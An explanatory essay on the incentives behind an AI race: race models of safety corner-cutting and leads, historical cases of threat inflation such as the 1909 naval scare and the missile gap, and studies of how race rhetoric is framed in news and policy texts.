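Take n teams that don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since whoever wins will succeed with probability s. Against this, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that number is negative. With μ = 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability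 range to the top, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not predictions about real laboratories. They illustrate how much e alone can affect the risk. With two teams and no change in the technology, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

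Claims about the AI race directly affect e. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A listener who believes this will put e close to 1. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he told them that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, so Hegseth was judging a rival's win to be worse than a failure of control.

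Enmity can also go above 1, meaning that a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who bought the newspaper advertisement, took it more seriously in 2025. In a passage quoted at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

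High enmity can be correct. If a rival government would use AI to control people abroad, its success is worse than one's own, and a speaker who says so is moving e toward its correct value. But the speaker needs grounds for the number, and it matters whose enmity it is. When one American developer beats another, e is high for the companies, because the loser's shareholders lose a great deal. It is close to zero for most Americans, who lose very little but still bear the risk of the race.

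In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify this commercial contest. Three laboratories compete for a prize that partly depends on arriving early, and a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all three. Each therefore counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of a head start. Gan borrows a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized the laboratories' joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If the laboratories chose their speeds separately but speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance would be 12 percent.

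Because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed, the exercise can't show that real companies race for this reason. It does show that sharing the danger among three companies explains little of that speed by itself. The calculation also omits customers' benefits and all losses outside the companies, so even the common rule may not set the pace the public would choose.

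### When the loss includes everyone

A company can have a high bias ratio only if it escapes most of the damage. It could plausibly do so in a bank failure, a wave of fraud or a collapse in some kinds of employment, but not in a disaster that kills everyone, including the executive who ordered the faster schedule.

Suppose an executive counts a win for her company as a gain of 10 and the loss of everything, including her life and her family, as a loss of 1,000. Going faster raises the chance of the win by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 to her. If she thinks speed adds a 0.1% chance of extinction, her expected loss is 1, and she accepts. If she thinks it adds a 5% chance, her expected loss is 50, and the prize would have to be more than 25 times as large for her to accept. Executives and critics who disagree about a danger of this kind therefore probably disagree mainly about how likely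 it is. Unequal shares of the prize still matter, since a person with nothing to gain would refuse even the 0.1% risk. They may also affect people's estimates of the risk, because someone with a fortune at stake has a reason to find low estimates convincing.

Fear of a shared disaster can give a state a selfish reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause. If both governments think losing control would do enough harm, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. If they think it would do somewhat less harm, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, and if they think it would do less still, both race. When the winner's advantage is smaller, less harm is needed to make pausing the better choice. Two of the seven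 authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The algebra doesn't depend on that affiliation, but the 15 percent figure deserves the same scrutiny as a company's estimate of the prize.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which winner and loser suffer a catastrophe alike, and finds that a winner-takes-all prize can still push them to deploy early. This is partly because Δd measures only the danger that one's own choice adds. A government convinced that its rival will release an unsafe system regardless will think waiting adds little safety. "China will build it anyway" is therefore a claim about Δd as well as about winning, and people who accept it will tolerate more haste even if they fear AI as much as before.

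In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model of two companies whose profits would both end in a disaster. Both race when the risk is low, and both slow down when it is high, without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome can be stable. The companies care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to society. The risk can therefore be low enough that both companies keep racing but high enough that the public would want them to stop.

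The two models have different implications for whether rivals should know each other's strength. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability to 67 percent when everybody does. Teams in that model choose only once, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other over time. Secrecy is dangerous in the second model because a company can break an understanding and build a lead before its rival notices. Real developers also respond to one another over time, which favors openness, at least where a company can still slow down.

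### How long a lead lasts

The arithmetic so far assumes a value for V, but people who make race claims rarely say how they arrived at one. V depends on how much a lead is worth each year and how many years it lasts. At $10 billion a year, the $100 billion prize in the opening example assumes a ten-year lead. With the other numbers unchanged, the country should accept the gamble only if the lead would last more than 25 years, while the company should accept if it would last more than two and a half. For a lead of six months, V is $5 billion, and even the company should refuse.

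Arbel and Tokson think leads in AI are short. Like Scott, they see no finish line, and they think neither side could win for good without conquering the other or threatening it into submission. They also argue that knowledge leaks, and that a leader who speeds up often brings competitors along. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It kept the method secret, but the release showed others that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Developers can also distill a competitor's model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges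 with its models.

Leaks also give customers a larger share of the prize, V, because similar models then compete. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having. They value it as they would a lead in any other important industry, where governments weigh the benefits against the downsides of lighter regulation.

Arbel and Tokson name two industries in which a lead has lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. They attribute these leads to factories, enormous investment and skills that workers learn on the job, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers. But advanced AI runs on chips that those machines make, and Arbel and Tokson suggest that a lasting lead in AI would depend on chips, data centers and electricity. If so, the durable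 part of the prize would go more to chip designers, manufacturers and power companies than to model developers. Some of it would also leave the United States, because the dominant supplier of the ultraviolet machines, ASML, is Dutch.

The expectation that leads will be short is harder to defend if AI can improve itself. If the best system does a growing part of the research on its own successor, a small lead could widen by itself, and six months might be worth more than ten ordinary years. Rendall and colleagues think the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do may be an early sign of this. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, that chips, factories and electricity would limit the pace, and that a rival would begin to catch up once its own systems could improve themselves. The answer depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder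 to find, and whether better software can make up for a shortage of chips.

Even a widening lead might not bring domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this with numbered levels of AI progress. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. They argue that keeping a rival 15 levels behind would be hard because its spies could steal the model. They rated the leading companies' security at two or three on a five-step scale, where five means protection against the best-resourced states. A rival that feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centers. Dung also co-wrote the papers by Roussel and colleagues and by Rendall and colleagues, so agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups.

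Nuclear weapons are another limit on the prize. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on much of the race. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because a defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its controls off computer networks, and an attacker can't rehearse a perfect first strike. On that view, a country with a huge lead in AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival, and both V and e would be smaller than talk of global dominance implies. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to stop a superweapon that could never have worked.

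### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people who take the dangers seriously still want to go faster, because they think a lead provides time that can be used later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay cast the United States as the defender of the free world, argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on making superintelligence safe. He argued that a country level with a rival could not stop without risking falling behind.

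The argument has some formal support. When every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. A trailing team can overtake only by cutting its precautions below the leader's by more than the gap in capability, so the leader lowers its own safety just enough to make that not worth the risk. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1. Aschenbrenner asked for a longer lead and also warned that the free world's survival was at stake. In this model, the higher enmity implied by that warning removes part of the safety gained from a longer lead.

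Racing to build a lead also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is current for half as long, and researchers have half as much time to study it. Suppose four generations would take 48 months at an ordinary pace and 24 in a race. A developer that finishes six months ahead and spends all six on safety has had 30 months for that research instead of 48. Supporters of speed answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants, so a month of work near the end is worth several at the beginning. They also doubt that the 48 months were ever available, since a rival might have raced regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that one country's choice affects the other's, so the whole argument depends mainly on how the rival is likely to respond.

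Sarah Kreps's case for speed doesn't depend on exploiting a lead. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that mistakes will do more harm as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also depends on openness as much as speed, but a race gives each side reasons for secrecy.

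A lead also improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal and China would wait while America pulled ahead. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American ruler escape control at home. A company that slowed down alone would gain less safety than it might hope. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies adopts the cautious pace, the others slow down only part of the way.

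The same figures would apply if the company in the opening example were ahead and had to decide whether to slow down. Slowing down would cost it $2 billion in expected gains and save it $0.5 billion in expected losses, so it would keep going. The country would lose $20 billion in expected gains and avoid $50 billion in expected losses, so it would want the company to slow down.

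## Naval scares, bomber and missile gaps, and who gained from them

Whether a country should accept a gamble like that one depends partly on how close its rival is. The people who inform a government about the rival often stand to gain from alarming reports. Britain had one such alarm before the First World War, and the United States had three during the Cold War. Enough records are now open to compare the warnings with what the rivals actually had.

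### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the Admiralty, the ministry in charge of the Royal Navy, warned the British cabinet that Germany was secretly building battleships ahead of its published timetable. HMS Dreadnought had made older battleships obsolete three years earlier, so both navies measured their strength in a new type of ship that neither yet had many of. According to the historian Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, a 2010 study of the Admiralty's files, British planners had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. They now thought 17 likely and 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. Britain imported much of its food and could starve if it lost control of the sea.

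The best-known source of the warning is Herbert Hall Mulliner, managing director of Coventry Ordnance Works, which had built a plant for heavy naval guns and had few orders for it. In May 1906 he told the government that Krupp, the German arms maker, was expanding its works at Essen. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account by critics of the arms trade, describes his lobbying over the next three years, up to a meeting with the prime minister in Downing Street on March 3, 1909. Ten days later the government published naval estimates £2.8 million higher than the year before. In June a London newspaper printed a letter of May 1906 about Krupp's expansion, and a cable report, *German Gun-Making*, reported it in New Zealand.

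Seligmann thinks Mulliner mattered much less than this. A senior officer who read the 1906 warning asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and the navy already knew that Krupp was expanding. Better evidence came from the naval attaché in Berlin, who reported in late 1908 that shipyards had received orders not due until April 1909 and were collecting materials. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, traveled to Danzig in February 1909 to check. When the Schichau shipyard refused to let him in, he walked onto the frozen water in front of it and saw that work had begun on a large battleship's keel. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year's work, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a full year.

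The Admiralty therefore discounted Mulliner because he wanted orders but relied on Dawson, whose company had at least as much to gain. Seligmann supposes that Dawson's naval background made the difference. Dawson was right about the keel, and the head of the German navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, admitted in March that he had promised two contracts early. Tirpitz said he wanted a better price and that the ships would not be finished any sooner. The Admiralty had already heard a similar explanation in August 1908, when the previous attaché, by his own account, told it that the yards were starting early to keep men in work during a slump. Ten days later Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, passed on almost the same words.

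The government ordered four dreadnoughts and reserved the right to order four more. Crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and in July the First Lord of the Admiralty, Reginald McKenna, committed the government to all eight. By then his reasons had changed. In the debate (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*), he first pointed to Austria and Italy, which each planned four large ships. He then said that Germany had laid down eleven in three years to Britain's eight, and that Britain would lose its superiority in ten or fifteen years if this continued. He counted one German ship as started early and did not claim "the faintest ground for alarm" in 1909.

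Private arms firms gained the most. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, in *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex*, found that these firms received 41 percent of the navy's orders for guns and munitions in 1909–10 and 78 percent in 1913–14, while the value of orders to state factories hardly changed. Between 1908 and 1913 net profits tripled at Vickers and doubled at Armstrong, its main rival. Coventry's naval work in hand rose from £83,000 in November 1908 to £1.1 million in January 1912. By then Mulliner had left with a payoff, and the navy's former director of ordnance ran the company. Coventry still lost money every year from 1908 to 1911 because its production was so inefficient. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis conclude that the contractors did not profiteer. Coventry's losses support this conclusion, but settling the question for Vickers would require the margin on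 each contract.

People who wanted the ships disagreed about who should pay for them. Part of the money was to come from the 1909 budget, in which the chancellor, David Lloyd George, raised taxes on land and high incomes. Arthur Lee, who spoke for the Conservatives in the July debate, demanded all eight ships at once but said that wanting them did not oblige his party to endorse "wild cat schemes for raising the money". By 1914 the naval budget had reached £51 million, up from about £31 million in 1906–07. In that year's debate, recorded in Hansard (1914), the Labour politician Philip Snowden complained that the navy had absorbed almost all the new revenue that voters had expected to go to old age, unemployment, schools and housing. He also said that so many members of Parliament held shares in arms firms that nobody could throw a stone at the benches opposite without hitting a shareholder.

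Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Its yards still took 36 to 40 months to finish a large ship, partly because Krupp and its partner delivered armor late, and neither of the two ships ordered early entered service early. But Seligmann concludes that the Admiralty believed its own warning. The prime minister had chosen McKenna to hold naval spending down, and one of the admirals gave the same figures in a private letter to a colleague. Lloyd George, who had dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", also had a reason to believe what he did, because he wanted the money for social reform. He was wrong about the early orders but right that the Admiralty's totals were too high.

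The eight ships also turned out to be useful. Winston Churchill, who had opposed them in cabinet, was running the navy when war came in 1914. He later wrote that he had been right about the numbers but was glad to have the ships. By his own figures from that year, which Lloyd-Jones and Lewis reproduce, Britain had received 21 of the dreadnoughts ordered since 1906 and Germany 17, a margin equal to the disputed second four.

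### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States, perhaps 800 by 1960. The Air Force's intelligence staff gave the highest figures. Generals repeated them to Congress in 1956 at hearings run by Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first secretary of the Air Force and wanted to be president.

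Evidence of Soviet bomber numbers was thin because the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, ten of the new bombers that the West called Bisons flew past the stands, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more. Foreign observers counted 28. Analysts then estimated how many planes Soviet factories could produce if they ran as intensively as American ones, and assumed the Soviets would build that many. The Admiralty had made the same mistake when it assumed German shipyards would build faster because they could.

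Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more in 1956 than President Eisenhower had requested, much of it for B-52 bombers. The American fleet eventually passed 2,500 bombers, but the bomber gap doesn't account for all of them. Most were medium-range B-47s, which the Air Force had begun buying years before the air show. Boeing, which designed both planes, gained from the extra orders, and so did Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that flew them. Soviet leaders also gained a reputation for strength by having bombers circle the airfield a few extra times.

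From 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, brought back photographs that did not support the estimates. The Soviet Union built about 125 Bison bombers, including prototypes, and they lacked the range to attack the most valuable American targets and return.

### The missile gap

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads to the United States. The new claim was that Soviet intercontinental missiles would soon outnumber American ones by so much that a surprise attack could destroy the American bomber force on the ground.

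Several groups promoted the idea of a missile gap for different reasons. Eisenhower had asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a former chairman of the Air Force-funded RAND Corporation, to study shelters against nuclear fallout. The committee went well beyond that. In November 1957 it urged him to spend about $44 billion more over five years and to raise the number of planned intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Eisenhower rejected most of its advice, but the gist soon reached newspapers. In August 1958 Symington took alarming figures to the director of the CIA. He brought his former aide Thomas Lanphier, by then an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. The same month Senator John F. Kennedy, who was running for reelection, spoke of a "missile gap" that the country could afford to close. He made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

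The agencies' estimates differed widely. The table compares them with the numbers that emerged later.

| Soviet long-range missiles | Air Force | CIA and most other agencies | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1963, as forecast in early 1960 | More than 800 | 350–450 | About 100 |
| In mid-1961, as estimated that June | About 120 | 50–100 | 4 |

The Army and Navy dissented from the June 1961 estimate and thought the Soviet Union had no more than a few missiles ready. They were right, but they also had an interest, because they would not get money that went to Air Force missiles. The order of the agencies' estimates, from highest to lowest, almost perfectly matched how much each agency stood to gain from a high number.

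In September 1961 American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet missiles to no more than 25, after Corona satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. By one count based on those photographs, the Soviet Union had 10 missiles in service and the United States had 57. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, had looked at the photographs himself and had already told reporters, weeks after taking office, that if there was a gap, it was in America's favor.

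The missile buildup went ahead even after the gap had disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which Boeing built for the Air Force, and 41 submarines carrying Lockheed missiles. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that McNamara, while asking for 950 Minutemen, privately agreed that 450 would do but thought 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress. The Air Force and its suppliers therefore kept most of what the gap had justified. The historian Christopher Preble adds that talk of a gap appealed to voters in places where Eisenhower's limits on military spending had eliminated factory jobs.

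Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gained for a while. He boasted that missiles were coming off the production line like sausages, which made him sound like an equal when he had almost none. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official exposed the bluff by publicly describing America's superiority. Many historians count this among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the next year, which endangered people in both the Soviet Union and the United States.

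It is harder to say whether Kennedy knew the claim was false. Eisenhower arranged briefings for him in July 1960, and some writers infer that Kennedy then knowingly repeated a false claim. But CIA director Allen Dulles recalled referring Kennedy to the Defense Department when he asked about the gap. The first successful Corona satellite flight came in August. U-2 planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force insisted that the missiles were in the rest. Eisenhower was confident that there was no gap, but he would not say why in public because he wanted to protect the secret flights.

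### Japan's chips and computers in the 1980s

The next alarm involved an ally, Japan, whose trade ministry began a ten-year project in 1982 to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason with stored knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the project could give Japan the lead in computing, and proposed a national American center in response. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold AI, so he was an expert with a commercial interest, much as Alexandr Wang was in 2025. American chipmakers warned separately that Japanese companies were selling memory chips below cost to drive them out of business, and that American weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers.

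The evidence about chips was strong. By 1986 Japanese companies made at least three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and Intel, which had pioneered DRAM, had stopped making it. The evidence about AI consisted mostly of Japan's own plans.

The alarm helped secure funding for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military research program that spent about $1 billion over ten years on AI and advanced computers. It also led to Sematech, a consortium of 14 chipmakers set up in 1987, to which the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust rules for companies doing research together. Under a 1986 agreement, Japan accepted minimum prices for its exported memory chips and a goal of giving foreign companies a fifth of its home chip market.

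Those minimum prices help show whose interests the chipmakers' "we" represented. Texas Instruments and Micron, which still made memory in the United States, could charge more, and so could their Japanese competitors, whose profits rose. American computer makers and their customers paid the higher prices.

Japan's fifth generation project ended in 1992 with little commercial success. American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales the following year, helped by their strength in microprocessors, new South Korean competition in memory and Japan's economic slump. Sematech's contribution is uncertain. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that its members spent about $300 million a year less on their own research than they otherwise would have. Public money may have replaced private money, or the companies may have stopped duplicating one another's work,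 which was one purpose of the consortium.

The wider hostility toward Japan also harmed Asian Americans. In June 1982, near Detroit, a Chrysler supervisor and his stepson, who had lost his job in the car industry, beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. A witness testified that the supervisor had blamed people like Chin for putting Americans out of work. A judge sentenced both men to probation and fines of $3,000. The killing arose from the rivalry over cars, before the dispute over chips reached its height, so neither Sematech nor the chip agreement caused it. But speakers in both disputes described "Japan" as a single opponent, and Chin's killers treated an American of Chinese descent as part of it. In 1992 the US Commission on Civil Rights linked resentment over trade with Japan to attacks on Asian Americans of every ancestry. Some scholars see a similar danger in talk of an AI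 race with China.

### Threat inflation and the trading of support

Political scientists call one pattern in these cases threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater or more urgent than the available evidence supports. Chaim Kaufmann, who studied the American case for invading Iraq, suggested in 2004 that officials are inflating a threat when they make claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, assume the worst on several unrelated questions, or hold reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence.

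In 1909 the Admiralty had to judge whether German yards could build faster, whether Krupp could supply guns and armor in time, and whether Tirpitz was lying. These were largely separate questions, and it gave the most alarming answer to each. If each answer had an independent, even chance of being right, all three would be right only one time in eight. A prudent navy might still prepare for that case, but it should tell the cabinet those odds.

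Under Kaufmann's test, the same claim can start as an honest mistake and become threat inflation once the speaker has seen better evidence. An estimate of several hundred Soviet missiles was a reasonable guess in 1958, when nobody had good photographs. The Air Force's figure of 120 in June 1961 is much harder to defend, because satellites had by then searched much of the Soviet Union and found almost none.

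Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), asks why such claims win in politics when most people pay for them. He was explaining why great powers expand until they provoke coalitions against themselves. He argues that narrow groups gain a great deal from a larger navy, a tariff or a colony, but each is too small to get its way alone. They therefore trade support, which political scientists call logrolling, and together present the package as necessary for the nation's survival.

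Suppose a country has 100 voters, including ten shipbuilders, ten grain growers and ten colonial traders. Each group wants a project that is worth 30 to the group and costs the country 50, shared equally. Each project would lose 90 to 10 if voted on separately. If the groups agree to support all three, each group gains 30 and pays a tenth of the total cost of 150, for a net gain of 15. The country spends 150 on projects worth 90, and the other 70 voters pay 1.5 each and get nothing.

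The three groups still have only 30 votes and need 21 more. They can get them by convincing 21 other voters that the package makes each of them safer by an amount worth more than 1.5. Snyder's myths, such as the belief that the enemy is about to strike or that it will back down if confronted, help persuade these voters. The groups have the money, the organization and often the inside information to spread the myths, and some leaders come to believe what their own side invented. The country as a whole would gain from the package if it really made every voter safer by an amount worth more than 0.6.

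Snyder's clearest example is Germany before 1914. Industrialists wanted a fleet, landowners wanted tariffs on grain and the army wanted plans for a quick offensive. Each group got what it wanted, and the combined policies antagonized Britain, Russia and France. On this account, the British scare was partly a reaction to a German claim about a race, which the Navy League had promoted to the German public with some of its funding from Krupp. Snyder thinks democracies suffer less from this problem because the people who bear the burden can vote a government out. But he argues that after 1945, American politicians who cared most about Europe compromised with those who cared most about Asia by taking on commitments in both.

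The theory fits some of the cases badly. McKenna was not an ally of the arms firms when he took office, and the wealthy Conservatives who called most loudly for eight ships were among the people Lloyd George wanted to tax to pay for them. Logrolling also occurs in nearly all politics, including the making of good laws, so finding a coalition of interests behind a policy shows who wanted it but not whether it was a mistake.

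### Sound warnings and useful mistakes

Some similar warnings were correct, and some threats were underestimated. Churchill spent the mid-1930s warning that Germany was building a large air force. He sometimes overstated its size but was right about the danger. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA judged that the Soviets would most likely have one by mid-1953. After overestimating Soviet missiles during the missile gap, American analysts spent much of the 1960s underestimating how many the Soviet Union would deploy. By about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

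Secrecy made honest mistakes likely in each military case. German officials kept the attaché out of the Danzig yard, and he took the refusal as a sign of guilt. Soviet leaders hid their weakness to appear strong. A government that conceals its forces makes its rival's worst-case estimates harder to dispute, so it bears some of the blame when those estimates are inflated.

Spending in the name of a race has also had wide benefits. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The agency that later ran Strategic Computing was founded the same year and built the network from which the internet grew. The designers of Minuteman's guidance system were among the first large buyers of integrated circuits, and their purchases helped make the circuits cheap. The Corona satellites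 did more than any argument to end fears of a missile gap, and later satellites let both sides check whether the other was keeping arms agreements. President Johnson said privately in 1967 that knowing the number of Soviet missiles was worth ten times the cost of the whole space program, because earlier guesses had led the country to build "things we didn't need to build".

Supporters of military spending often count the wages it pays as a benefit. Snowden told the Commons in 1914 that it would be just as profitable to employ the same workers "to make fireworks and let them off". His objection answers the argument from jobs but not the one from schools or satellites, which were useful in themselves. How much the rivalry added there depends on what Congress would have funded without a rival to fear, and in 1958 it probably would have funded less.

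Judging a new alarm by these cases also raises a selection problem. False alarms make good stories, with a villain, high costs and a surprise at the end. When a government heeds a sound warning and nothing happens, there is little to write about, and the warning may even look false afterward. Suppose a century produced 50 sound warnings and 50 false ones, and people remember 10 of the sound ones and 40 of the false ones. Going by the remembered cases, they would conclude that 80 percent of warnings are false, when the real figure is 50 percent. Warnings that governments ignored before a disaster, such as Churchill's, are also easy to remember, and hawks cite them as readily as doves cite the missile gap.

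People also choose precedents to suit their purposes. Arming All Sides recounts how Tirpitz, to keep the naval race going, compared Churchill's 1912 proposal for a pause in shipbuilding to the Mulliner scare, a false alarm, and called both dishonest. In 1979 a member of the House of Lords told Mulliner's story to warn against alarm about Soviet weapons and slow that arms race.

A fairer test is to check every estimate one institution made about one subject. A 1979 review of American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1970s found a mixed record. The analysts were generally right about when new multiple-warhead missiles would enter service, but they overestimated construction at Soviet bases and underestimated how quickly the missiles would become more accurate. Because the errors ran both ways, knowing that a warning came from an agency with a stake in it was a reason to check the warning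 but not a reliable guide to correcting it.

Claims about AI are in one respect easier to check than claims about missiles, because anyone can test a Chinese model on the day its developer releases it, whereas nobody outside the Soviet government could count its missiles in 1958. But most of the worst errors in these cases were forecasts of how fast a rival would build over the next two to five years, and testing today's models is only of limited help in making such forecasts.

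## What speeches, hearings, news and Chinese policy texts say

Forecasts of what China will build over the next few years reach the public through news reports, official documents and testimony to legislators. Researchers have collected such texts in the United States and China and sorted them by who was speaking, what they wanted and whom they claimed to protect.

### Competition language in the news

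The largest of these collections comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Mainframes* searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Foreign Affairs and Defense One, a website about the US military. A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasizes some features and options and leaves out others. *Mainframes* looked for the competition frame, which covered any description of AI as a race between countries or companies, including "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent".

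The researchers then sorted the uses by purpose into motivation, explanation and critique. A senator who says the Pentagon needs more money because China is ahead is using the frame to motivate change. A reporter who writes that two countries are competing for engineers is using it to explain. Someone who objects that "arms race" is the wrong comparison is critiquing it. Most uses were explanation, though the share of articles with motivation or critique grew.

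The number of articles using the race frame rose over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. For example, if 30 of 60 articles on AI mention a race in one year and 200 of 1,000 do a few years later, the share falls from a half to a fifth even though readers come across the idea much more often.

Using the race frame to motivate action matters most for judging interests, because this use comes with a request. In the United States, the people who used the frame this way came most often from the technology sector, which builds AI, the Senate, which votes money for it, and the Department of Defense, which buys it. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments. Interests could explain the American result, but so could reporters calling the people who know the subject. To separate the two explanations, CSET would have needed to compare how often the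 same groups spoke about AI without mentioning a race. For example, if technology executives supplied 60 percent of all quotations about AI, it would mean little that they also supplied 60 percent of the calls to win.

The choice of outlets also affects the findings. Motivation and critique were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion pieces, than in Reuters, and a website about the military will naturally quote the Pentagon. CSET called its findings provisional, and the period they cover ends three years before the release of ChatGPT and the American chip restrictions.

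### What government reports and scientists want to protect

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read far fewer texts but much more closely. Their 25 American documents came from government bodies, from technical and scientific organizations or experts, and from two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. They drew up a list of codes, or labels for themes such as "adversary" or "regulation", and revised it after a first reading, ending with thirty. They then counted how often each code applied and which codes appeared together.

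"Security" came first with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "control" with 659 and "militarization" with 575. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The proportions differed widely between documents. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, militarization made up 10.7 percent of all codes and regulation 3.3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, militarization made up 1.6 percent and regulation 20.3 percent. The commission's report referred to China 696 times.

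Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that government bodies describe AI in terms of their own jobs. They also considered whether the president's politics shaped the language instead, since most of the threat-heavy documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-heavy ones from Biden's. But Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies was more like the risk-heavy documents, and they had too few texts to settle the question.

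Most of the scientists in the collection claimed to speak for a larger group. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, issued statements in Venice, Beijing and Oxford that warned of catastrophe for humanity and asked states to act together. Some of the documents that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put in the technical group instead represented one side. These included Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a policy agenda from more than a hundred conservative organizations. Project 2025 called for Americans to stop helping the Chinese Communist Party's AI efforts.

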